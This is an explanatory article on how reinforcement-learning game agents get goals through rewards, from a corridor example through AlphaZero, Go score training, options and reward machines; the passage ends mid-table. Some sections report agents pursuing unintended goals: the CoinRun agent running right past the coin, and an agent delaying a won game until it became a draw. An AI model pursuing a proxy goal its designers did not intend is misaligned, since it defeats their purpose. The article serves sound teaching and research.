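# How game-playing agents are given goals, divide them into subgoals and choose among them

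## What a goal is for a game-playing agent

A game-playing agent is a computer program that observes the position in a game and chooses a move, repeating this until the game ends. Many of these programs use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It receives a number after each action and, over many games, shifts towards the actions that lead to higher totals. The designer sets the goal by choosing which outcomes earn which numbers. A chess program may receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and training adjusts the program to raise its total.

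In some games, a single number given to the agent at the end is enough to define its goal. In longer games, the agent may play for hours before it scores anything, so designers break the goal into subgoals. Other agents have several goals at once, such as gathering food and staying alive, so part of the program has to choose which goal determines the next move. Computer scientists and researchers who study animal behaviour both call this problem action selection.

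### A three-step game

A game small enough to work out by hand shows most of the vocabulary. A corridor has three squares, with an exit beyond the third, and the agent starts on square 1. On each square, it can either stop, which earns 6 and ends the game, or walk one square to the right. Walking earns nothing until the final step through the exit, which earns 10.

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, which here is just the number of the square. The actions are walking and stopping. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. For example, "always walk" is one policy, and "toss a coin on every square" is another. The reward is the number the agent receives after a step.

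Agents try to collect a large return, which is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always walks receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so with γ = 0.9 its return from square 1 is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Its return is 9 from square 2 and 10 from square 3. Each return is the next reward plus γ times the return from the following square (8.1 = 0 + 0.9 × 9), and most learning algorithms use this relation.

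When chance plays a part, the return varies from game to game, so the useful quantity is its average. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. The Q-value of an action is the return it can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. The coin-tossing agent's values can be calculated by working backwards from the exit. On square 3 it earns 10 half the time and 6 the other half, so the value of that square is 8. Walking from square 2 therefore has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and stopping has a Q-value of 6, so the value of square 2 is their average, 6.6. Walking from square 1 has a Q-value of 0.9 × 6.6 = 5.94.

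| Square | Q-value of stopping | Q-value of walking, if the agent always walks afterwards | Q-value of walking, if it tosses a coin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.1 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, walking is clearly the better opening for an agent that will go on walking, but slightly worse for one that will toss coins. A Q-value is always defined for an action together with a policy, though people often speak loosely of "the value of a move".

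The best policy depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards. If γ drops to 0.5, walking all the way from square 1 has a return of only 2.5, so the best policy is to stop at once and take the 6. The best policy changes at a γ of about 0.77, where 10γ² = 6. Discounting also keeps the return finite in a game that never ends. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

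### Learning the values

Nobody can fill in such a table by hand for a game of realistic size. A learning agent starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them as it plays. After each step it forms a target, which is the reward it has just received plus γ times its estimate of what comes next, and it moves the old Q-value a small fraction α (alpha) of the way towards that target. Two standard algorithms differ only in that estimate:

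Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here s and a are the present state and action, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent takes there. Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action) updates its estimates using a′, so it learns the values of the policy the agent is following, including its random exploratory actions. Q-learning instead uses the action with the highest estimated value in s′, which lets it learn the values of the best policy even while the agent follows a different one.

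Suppose the corridor agent currently rates walking from square 1 at 7, walking from square 2 at 9, and stopping at 6. It walks from square 1 to square 2, where the coin comes up "stop". Sarsa's target is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for walking from square 1 falls from 7 to 6.84. Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the estimate rises to 7.11. Over enough games, with α shrinking, Sarsa would settle at 5.94 and Q-learning at 8.1, the two figures in the first row of the table. Real agents also deliberately act at random some of the time during training, because they have to try an action to find out what it is worth.

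### A bunny with two goals

The corridor has one goal. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes an agent with two, in an example adapted from a world that Sprague and Ballard used in 2003. A bunny lives on a 5×5 grid with a piece of food and a wolf. On each step it moves north, south, east or west. When the bunny reaches the food, it eats, and new food appears somewhere else. When it meets the wolf, the wolf eats it, and the bunny reappears in a new place. Play never ends, and γ is 0.9.

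Simpkins and Isbell give each goal its own module, a part of the agent that learns values for that goal alone, from that goal's own reward:

| Module | Reward when the event happens | Reward on every other step |
|---|---|---|
| FindFood | +1.0 for eating | −0.1, for growing hunger |
| AvoidWolf | −1.0 for meeting the wolf | +0.1, for surviving |

The formula for endless games gives a bunny that never eats a FindFood return of −0.1 × 10 = −1, and a bunny that never meets the wolf an AvoidWolf return of +1. A bunny that always avoids the wolf but starves therefore does perfectly on AvoidWolf and very badly on FindFood.

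One reason for splitting the agent into modules is that it then has fewer Q-values to learn. The bunny, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, so a learner that tracks all three has 25³ = 15,625 states and, with four actions in each, 62,500 Q-values. FindFood tracks only the bunny and the food, and AvoidWolf tracks only the bunny and the wolf, so each has 25² = 625 states. Together, the two modules have 5,000 Q-values.

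The drawback of this saving is that the modules can favor different moves. Suppose the bunny is in the second column of a row, the wolf in the third and the food in the fourth. For FindFood, going east twice brings −0.1 and then +1, a return of −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 up to the first meal. Going west first adds two steps to the trip and cuts the return to about 0.46. FindFood therefore ranks east above west, and would do so wherever the wolf stood, because its state doesn't include the wolf. For AvoidWolf, a step east into the wolf brings an immediate reward of −1. The bunny can make only one move, and neither table of Q-values determines which module it should follow.

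Having two goals also affects how each module should learn. FindFood may rate a step highly because food lies two squares further on, but AvoidWolf may take over before the bunny gets there. A module that uses Q-learning values each move as if it will control every later one, whereas a module that uses Sarsa learns from the moves the bunny actually makes. Which method works better depends on how the agent combines its modules.

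### Goals in sequence and goals at the same time

One goal can also be a subgoal of another, which means it matters because it helps achieve the other. In an adventure game with a locked door, for example, the agent fetches the key and then goes to the door. If the door is already open, the key is worth nothing. The agent works on one goal at a time, and its main difficulties are finding useful subgoals and knowing when one is finished.

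The bunny needs to eat and to escape the wolf, and doing one does not reduce the need for the other. Both goals therefore matter at every step, and a move that helps one may hurt the other. Simpkins and Isbell distinguish two research traditions in the same way. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a problem in time and treats an intermediate task as one long action, while modular reinforcement learning divides it into parts that run concurrently, where each part observes the same moves and receives its own reward.

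The distinction between subgoals and separate goals is not as sharp as it sounds. Simpkins and Isbell use the word "subgoal" for what each module learns, which is partly justified because, in their account, the bunny eats and runs away for the same reason, to live longer. In practice, the two cases differ in whether the goals can be pursued one after the other, as with the key and then the door. Eating and avoiding the wolf can't be ordered this way, so the designer has to specify in the program how much danger a meal is worth. A single agent can have both arrangements, as when the bunny heads for a corner to get around the wolf so that it can eat.

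### Three things called "the goal"

So far "the goal" has meant whatever the reward measures. People also use the word for what the designer wants and for what the trained agent's behaviour tends towards, and mixing up these three meanings causes a good deal of confusion. DeepMind, the AI laboratory, has names for a similar division. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) introduced the post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that opened the laboratory's safety blog, and Analytics India Magazine lists the terms as the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behaviour). For a learning agent, the reward is the central part of the blueprint.

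The rewards and the discount factor can describe a different goal from the one the designer had in mind. Suppose the corridor's designer wants the agent to leave by the exit, and so sets a reward of 10 for leaving and 6 for stopping. If the designer also sets γ to 0.5, the best policy is to stop on square 1 every time. Training has then worked perfectly, and the agent collects the highest return available, but it never leaves by the exit.

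An agent's behaviour can also diverge from the reward, even when the reward matches what the designer wants. This is harder to spot. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The reward is 1 when the agent first gets the coin and 0 otherwise, which is what the designer wants. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes tests in which researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent often ran past it to the end of the level, and seemed to have learned to move right. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

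This can happen because two different goals can produce the same return during training. As long as the coin sits at the far end, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" lead to the same moves and earn the same reward at the same moment, so the total reward can't favour one over the other, however long training lasts.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's behaviour in some setting as consistent with a goal if an observer can view the agent as performing that task well without further training. The definition does not require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it, and it allows one agent to be consistent with several goals at once, as the CoinRun agent was during training.

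A high score does not show which of those goals the agent has. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at dodging monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. An agent that only runs to the right will pick up a fair number of coins that lie in its way. To find out which goal the agent is following, an observer has to change the game so that the candidate goals require different moves, and then see where the agent goes.

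## Specifying a single goal: winning a board game

With the chess rewards from the previous section (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else), the agent can receive a nonzero reward only when the game ends. This is called a terminal reward. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return from every position is the final result of the game, which researchers write as z. The value of a position is the average result from there, which equals the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. If the agent wins 50% of the time from some position, draws 30% and loses 20%, the value is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

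Even this simple scheme requires deciding how much a draw is worth. If a draw scores 0, a guaranteed draw is worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing. Football leagues award 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, so the even chance is worth 1.5 points and the draw only 1. An agent trained on football points would therefore take more risks in level positions.

### The AlphaZero training loop

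AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from only the rules and this terminal reward. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go. Every game ended in a win or a loss, so it estimated the probability of winning. AlphaZero instead estimates the expected result, which takes draws into account.

At its centre is a neural network, a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters. The network takes a position s and produces two outputs: p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of z for the player whose turn it is. The parameters start out random. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that improves them:

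1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the result in the average value, Q, of every move along the line.
2. **Move.** The program counts how often the simulations tried each move and turns the counts into probabilities, π. If three moves received 600, 150 and 50 visits, their probabilities are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. During training, the program draws its move at random from these probabilities.
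3. **Result.** The same network plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine z.
4. **Record.** The program stores every position with its π and with z, switching the sign of z where necessary so that +1 always means a win for the player who was about to move.
5. **Update.** Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors on the stored positions, and the new network plays the next games.

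The simulations can't try everything, so they need a rule for choosing which moves to follow. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives AlphaGo Zero's rule, which is to take the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the move's average value in the simulations so far, and U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The simulations follow a move with a high P early on, but its bonus shrinks with every visit, so they keep following it only if its Q is high.

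The update in step 5 reduces a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the predicted result was from the real one. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. With p at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three moves above, it comes to about 0.85, and it would fall to about 0.70 if p matched π exactly. The last term, with strength c, discourages large parameters θ, which helps prevent the network from fitting its training games too closely.

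Only the first term contains the result of the game. The result affects the move probabilities indirectly, because they are trained to copy a search that uses v to compare moves. The search is worth copying because it plays much better than the network alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the difference in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055 when it always played its most probable move, and 5,185 with the search.

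### How the result reaches the opening

This reward does not score individual moves, but the program labels every position it stored with the final z. A single label is unreliable because a player may blunder on move 5 and still win after the opponent blunders on move 40. The position after the first blunder then gets a label that is too favorable to the player who made it.

Over many games, these errors tend to average out. The squared error (z − v)² is smallest on average when v equals the mean of the labels. If an opening position occurs in 1,000 games, and the player to move wins 550 of them, draws 100 and loses 350, then training pulls v towards the mean, 0.2. This requires many games. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go.

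The search provides a second route, because some simulations near the end of a game reach finished positions, which the program scores exactly from the rules. These scores improve the choice of moves just before the end, which makes the labels for slightly earlier positions more accurate, and so on back towards the opening. The corridor's values came from a similar calculation that worked backwards from the exit.

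The terminal reward was enough to produce very strong play. The 2018 version of the work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, and lost 6. The other 839 were draws, so the average z was about 0.15. In several of these games, AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage. Older chess programs used handwritten formulas that counted pieces, but AlphaZero's reward did not depend on piece counts. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

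Playing like an expert and winning are different goals, even though experts play to win. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go, with a network of the same design trained to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted the moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

A reward given only at the end of the game makes it hard to tell which moves deserve the credit. Adding hints for intermediate positions might help, but *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero* (Boeckx and Neyt, 2026) found only a small benefit in Othello, and that benefit shrank as the search grew.

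### Winning or winning by more

Go ends with a score as well as a winner, so a designer could reward the margin of victory instead of the win itself. The two rewards can favour different moves. Suppose move A wins by half a point with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses by half a point, while move B wins by 20 points with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses by 5. An agent rewarded only for winning would prefer A, but an agent rewarded for the margin would prefer B, because its expected margin is 12.5 points, compared with 0.4 for A.

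| Move | Expected reward for the result (+1 or −1) | Expected reward for the margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 − 0.1 = **0.8** | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 5 = **12.5** |

An agent that maximises the first reward plays A. An agent that maximises the second plays B, accepting a 20-percentage-point lower chance of winning for a larger average margin. The designer can combine the two rewards by adding λ times the margin to the result, but must then choose λ. Move A is worth 0.8 + 0.4λ and move B is worth 0.4 + 12.5λ, so the agent plays B when λ is above about 0.033, which means that a point of margin is worth more than about a thirtieth of a win.

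Rewarding only the result also has a drawback. When every available move wins, all the moves have the same value, so the agent has no reason to choose the one that keeps the most points or finishes the game soonest. Strong Go programs are known for making careless-looking moves late in games they are winning. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, add that these moves occasionally lose the program its advantage and then the game.

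#### Training on the score

Go programmers had long said, without published evidence, that training an AlphaGo-style program on the score difference doesn't work. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) tested the claim by training a version of Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, to predict the final score difference on a 9×9 board. The difference was divided by 81 to fit a scale from −1 to 1. Although the networks were trained on score, a new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against it. Training stopped after 1.4 million self-play games, when 40 successive candidates had failed to replace the current network.

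The resulting program played sensibly but was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than SAI, a similar program that the same group had trained on wins and losses. By the Elo formula, it would beat SAI about once in 5,600 games. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, despite holding a clear advantage several times. In balanced positions, it tended to play for a bigger lead when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result.

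This overreaching looks like an agent playing move B, and the score-based reward may well have caused it. The experiment is weaker evidence that score training must fail, because it was one training run on a small board, and the researchers adjusted the network's size and learning rate by rule of thumb as they went. Elo also counts only wins, which the network's training target did not measure directly.

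In principle, the two goals don't have to conflict. A perfect player that maximised its guaranteed margin would win every game in which it could force a win, because any win has a better margin than any loss. A and B conflict when the outcome is uncertain, and a learning agent is always uncertain. A small error also matters more on the score scale, where the gap between winning by half a point and losing by half a point is one point out of a possible range of 162. On the win scale, that gap is the entire range.

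Two other Go programs pursue points without making the score the main target. KataGo maximises a mixture of its winning chances and a curved function of the score, which its developer tuned by hand. SAI learns from wins and losses but can give the losing side imaginary bonus points, so that the leader has to extend its lead to stay ahead.

#### Using only a ranking of outcomes

To tune KataGo's curve, someone has to decide how many points are worth a given risk of losing. Schmidt and colleagues tried to avoid that decision with a method that needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. For example, a quick win ranks above a slow win, and any win ranks above a draw. After each game, the program compares the outcome with those of recent self-play games. The reward is 2f − 1, where f is the fraction of those games that ended worse for the same side, so it runs from −1 to 1.

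The reward for a given outcome therefore changes during training. A narrow win may beat 90% of games early on and only 50% later, when the program plays better. A value the network learned earlier would then refer to an outdated reward, so the researchers had the network predict the outcome itself: the chances of a win, draw or loss, and the number of moves remaining in a win or a loss. The program then uses the latest record to convert this prediction into a value.

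The method was tested on the opposition game, a simplified chess endgame with two kings on a 3×9 board. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far end, and the game is a draw if nobody has won after 180 moves. After every 25 training games, the agent played 18 games against a perfect player. It lost marks for each defeat, and more if the defeat was quick.

| Reward in training | Result against the perfect player |
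|---|---|
| Win, draw or loss only | Slow to stop making moves that delayed a won game until it timed out, and never reached a perfect score |
| Hand-tuned bonus for speed | Reached optimal play quickly |
| Rank among recent games | Began slowly, then learned optimal play quickly |
| Rank, with an extra bonus for winning | Learned faster at first, then stalled for a while before improving |

The comparison favours the hand-tuned reward, because the researchers also used that reward to evaluate the agents. Even so, the first row shows a weakness in the plain win signal. An agent that gets the same reward for winning now or later can keep postponing the win until the game becomes a draw. The ranking method fixed this without anyone having to decide how much to reward speed, although only in a very small game. Schmidt and colleagues left score-based games such as Go for later work.

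Applying their formula to moves A and B shows that the method does not remove the trade-off. The record of recent games decides it instead. Imagine two records of 100 games for the agent's side:

| Number of recent games with a worse outcome | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Than losing by 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Than losing by half a point | 45 | 60 |
| Than winning by half a point | 50 | 85 |
| Than winning by 20 | 95 | 98 |
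| **Average f for move A** | 0.495 | **0.825** |
| **Average f for move B** | **0.725** | 0.716 |

With the first record, big wins are much rarer than narrow ones, so the agent chooses the riskier move, B. In the second, the agent's side usually loses, so any win ranks near the top and the agent prefers the safer move. The ranking is the same both times. A designer who cares how much risk the agent takes would still have to intervene. The last version of the experiment does this by adding an extra bonus for winning, but the designer then has to choose the size of the bonus.

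### Strong play and perfect play

A win signal can also produce an agent that wins often but misses available wins. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) looked for these misses in Connect Four and Chomp, two games where a solver can identify the best moves. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the poisoned top left square loses.

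For each game, they trained ordinary AlphaZero agents and a second group with an extra loss term that pushed the network's move probabilities towards the solver's choices. Both groups had the same reward, search and value labels. They then checked 60 self-play games for each agent type on each board, drawn from three training seeds.

| Game | Ordinary AlphaZero: best moves | Ordinary: games without a mistake | With solver's help: best moves | With help: games without a mistake |
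|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |

On square Chomp boards, an ordinary agent played a sample game perfectly. It opened with the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which left a single row and a single column, and then copied each of its opponent's moves in the other line. Rectangular boards have no equally simple strategy, and on both of those tested, the ordinary agents made a mistake on their first move.

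One reason for the mistakes may be that z records how a game turned out, which can differ from how good a position was. In ordinary Connect Four games, the agents reached 814 positions in which the player to move would lose against best play. That player went on to win from 117 of them, or 14.4%, because the opponent failed to take advantage. The program stored those 117 positions with a label of +1. If both sides keep missing the same reply, more games will not average the error away, because they will keep producing the same wrong label.

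This explanation does not fit all the figures. Wrong labels of this kind were much rarer in ordinary Chomp (3.1% and 4.3% on the two boards), where the agents played worse. With the solver's help on the 9×10 board, the rate of these wrong labels rose to 14% even though play improved. Kong and colleagues conclude that the learning signal is a plausible bottleneck but that they have not isolated it. Scale is another possible cause, because each Chomp agent trained on only 7,000 games, thousands of times fewer than AlphaZero had for chess.

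Even with the solver's help, the agents that played 10×11 Chomp perfectly from the opening found the best move in only 29 of 35 randomly chosen positions, perhaps because good play never reaches many of them. A learning agent is also unnecessary for a game that has a perfect solver. Still, the study shows that an agent can learn to pursue a goal imperfectly even when the reward describes that goal exactly.

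### When one reward is enough

All these schemes express a goal as a single number to maximise. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in his reward hypothesis that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

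They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of what happens and what the agent does, and between lotteries in which chance picks the history. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
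- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of some third lottery C never changes which of them is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Continuity requires that a chess player who ranks a draw between a win and a loss has some probability p at which winning with probability p, and otherwise losing, is as good as a draw. This probability sets the value of a draw relative to a win and a loss. The usual rewards of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss put p at one half, while football's 3, 1 and 0 points put it at one third.

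Together, the four conditions guarantee a utility u, a number for each history whose average ranks the lotteries correctly. This is still not quite a reward of the usual kind, because the contribution of a move to u might depend on everything that happened before it. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. In terms of utility, it requires that adding the same step t before two histories A and B multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

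u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if there is a reward r and a discount γ for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and later history h. This is the relation between successive returns in the corridor, except that the discount may now vary from step to step.

Winning at chess satisfies the fifth condition with γ = 1, because an extra quiet move before a checkmate doesn't change who won. A player who also prefers to win sooner and lose later can use a γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, each extra step multiplies both the value of a coming win and the −1 of a coming loss by 0.99, so a later win is worth less and a later loss is less bad. Some goals fail the conditions, including certain goals that maximise one quantity while strictly limiting another.

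Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that builds the reward and discount from preferences that meet the conditions. The designer still has to supply those preferences, and the theorem does not guarantee that an agent will learn well from the resulting reward.

Winning a board game is an unusually easy goal to specify because the rules already define which outcomes count as wins, and a program can check for them without human judgement. AlphaZero uses the rules to work out the consequences of moves, recognise when a game has ended and score the final position. Events beyond the board don't affect the result.

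In chess, the result can depend on earlier positions, because a game is drawn when a position occurs three times or 50 moves pass without progress. Silver and colleagues therefore gave the network the last eight positions, along with counts of repetitions and of moves without progress. They also declared chess and shogi training games drawn if they went on too long. This would have given a program that could not win a reason to stall, although the limits in real chess have much the same effect.

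The time limit also means that every training game produces a result, even at the start when both sides move at random. Some of those games end in a win, and the network can begin to learn from them. An agent in a long adventure game, by contrast, may wander at random for thousands of steps without reaching a reward.

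## Dividing a goal into subgoals

DoorKey is a small puzzle in MiniGrid, a collection of grid games that researchers use to test learning agents. A wall with a locked door splits the grid in two. The agent has to pick up a key, open the door and walk to a goal square on the far side, and it receives no reward until it gets there.

A new agent moves more or less at random, so the time it needs to find the reward depends on how many correct moves it must make in a row. Suppose the agent has four possible moves at each step and only one sequence works. Moving at random, it finds a 10-move sequence about once in a million tries (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576) and a 20-move sequence about once in a trillion. With an extra reward at the halfway point of the 20-move sequence, the agent could learn one half and then the other in about two million tries. However, the agent may settle for collecting the extra reward.

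Real games allow many routes, so the true numbers are less extreme. Even so, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a standard Q-learning agent with a neural network on an 8×8 DoorKey grid for 20,000 steps, and its final success rate was zero.

Even after an agent has found a reward, learning to reach it efficiently can still be hard, because discounting shrinks distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 500 steps away is worth about 0.0066 now, and taking two extra steps lowers that by only 0.00013. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) point out in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* that training becomes difficult when such differences are small compared with the errors in the agent's value estimates. Early in training, these estimates may be almost the same for every action, so the agent has little reason to prefer one.

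### Options

An option is a piece of behaviour that the agent can choose as if it were a single move. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the idea in 1999. Their definition has three parts: the set of states where the option may start, the policy it follows while it runs, and a termination condition β(s), which gives the probability that it ends in state s. A designer could write three options for DoorKey:

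| Option | May start when | Policy | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch key | The key is on the floor | Walk to the key and pick it up | The agent holds the key |
| Open door | The agent holds the key and the door is locked | Walk to the door and unlock it | The door is open |
| Reach goal | The door is open | Walk to the goal square | The agent is on the goal square |

A higher-level policy chooses among the options. It can learn by Q-learning, with the update adjusted for the number of steps the option takes. If option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in s′, the update is:

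Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, o)]

Suppose fetching the key takes 8 steps, opening the door 6 and walking to the goal 5, with a reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.9. The Q-value of "reach goal" is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The Q-value of "open door" is 0.9⁶ × 0.656 = 0.349, and that of "fetch key" is 0.9⁸ × 0.349 = 0.150. The higher-level policy passes the reward back through three choices, while an agent that learned step by step would have to pass it back through 19 moves to reach the same figure.

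In this small game, the start conditions leave only one option available at each stage. With several keys and doors, the agent would have to learn which option to choose. In either case, it has to learn each option's policy, usually from a separate reward for reaching that option's end.

Some researchers leave out the start condition. *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Illanes, Yan and colleagues, defines an option as a policy plus the set of states it should reach. This definition is easier to write down, but it lets the agent choose "reach goal" while the door is still locked.

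### Goal-conditioned policies

Each of the three DoorKey options needs its own policy, although all three involve walking around the same grid. A single goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), replaces them by taking the subgoal g as an input. Changing g from "key" to "door" changes what the agent does without changing its network's parameters.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal for such an agent as a compact description of the goal paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. For the key, the description could be a single word or a pair of coordinates, and the function could return 1 once the agent holds the key.

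A single policy trained to reach many goals can also learn from its failures. Suppose the agent aims for square (5, 2), ends up on square (3, 4) and receives no reward. Hindsight experience replay relabels the attempt as if (3, 4) had been the goal, so it counts as a success. The agent still doesn't know how to reach (5, 2), but it has learned how to reach (3, 4), and after enough attempts it can reach most of the grid.

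Problems arise when the description of a subgoal leaves out something important. An agent without the key can satisfy "stand next to the door" and then be unable to open it. Serris and colleagues call this a goal-chaining problem, in which the agent reaches one subgoal in a state that blocks the next. They compared training methods on five simulated control tasks, using the same handwritten planner for each method. One method trained the policy to act the same way for a distant goal as for a subgoal on the way there. It worked well except on two tasks with legged robots, where chaining problems appeared.

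Their own method values a state by adding the discounted rewards for every subgoal still ahead. With the DoorKey distances above, that gives 0.9⁷ + 0.9¹³ + 0.9¹⁸ = 0.88 at the start, compared with 0.15 for the final goal alone. Most of the value comes from nearby events, so the agent gets a clearer signal. If the agent reached the key in a way that spoiled the route to the door, it would also lose the later terms. The method had the best average result over the five tasks. It uses the subgoals only during training. The finished policy receives just the final goal, so the agent needs no planner when it plays.

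### Reward machines

An agent that follows subgoals during play needs to track which one is due. It can do this with a reward machine, which is a finite automaton (a finite set of states with rules for moving between them). Illanes and colleagues define it by its set of states U, a starting state u₀, a function δᵤ that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's latest observations, and a function δᵣ that gives the reward for each change of state. A separate labelling function turns positions in the game into observations such as "holds the key".

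| Machine state | Subgoal due | Observation that changes the state | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Fetch key | The agent holds the key | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | Open door | The door is open | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ | Reach goal | The agent is on the goal square | u₃ (finished) | 1 |

Any other observation leaves the machine in its current state. This version is therefore slightly wrong for MiniGrid, where the agent can drop the key. If it did, the machine would stay in u₁ with "open door" as the subgoal, although the agent could no longer open the door. The designer would have to add a rule that returns the machine from u₁ to u₀ when the agent drops the key.

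Reward machines are especially useful when the reward depends on something that happened earlier. In OfficeWorld, one of the test games that Illanes and colleagues used, an agent collects coffee and mail and takes both to an office. The agent can be in the same place with or without the coffee, but the machine will be in a different state. The machine can also let the agent collect the two items in either order if each of its states is a set of completed steps. The three steps (coffee, mail and delivery) form 2³ = 8 possible sets, but only five can occur because delivery comes last.

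Illanes and colleagues described what each high-level action requires and changes, and a planning program worked out the steps, so they didn't have to write a machine for each task by hand. They then restricted the agent to options that could move the machine forward. On new tasks in OfficeWorld and in a grid game based on Minecraft, this agent learned good policies after very little training. Agents with the same options but no restriction needed up to ten times as many steps just to match a simple agent that followed one fixed plan. However, all of them started with partly trained options, and the method needs somebody to supply a good description of the high-level actions.

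### Where the subgoals come from

A designer who knows the game can simply list the subgoals. An agent can also look for them in its own experience, often by searching for bottlenecks, which are states that many successful routes share. Imagine a record of 100 attempts at a two-room maze, of which 20 reached the goal:

| Square | Successful attempts that crossed it | Failed attempts that crossed it |
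|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 20 of 20 | 10 of 80 |
| Middle of the first room | 9 of 20 | 40 of 80 |

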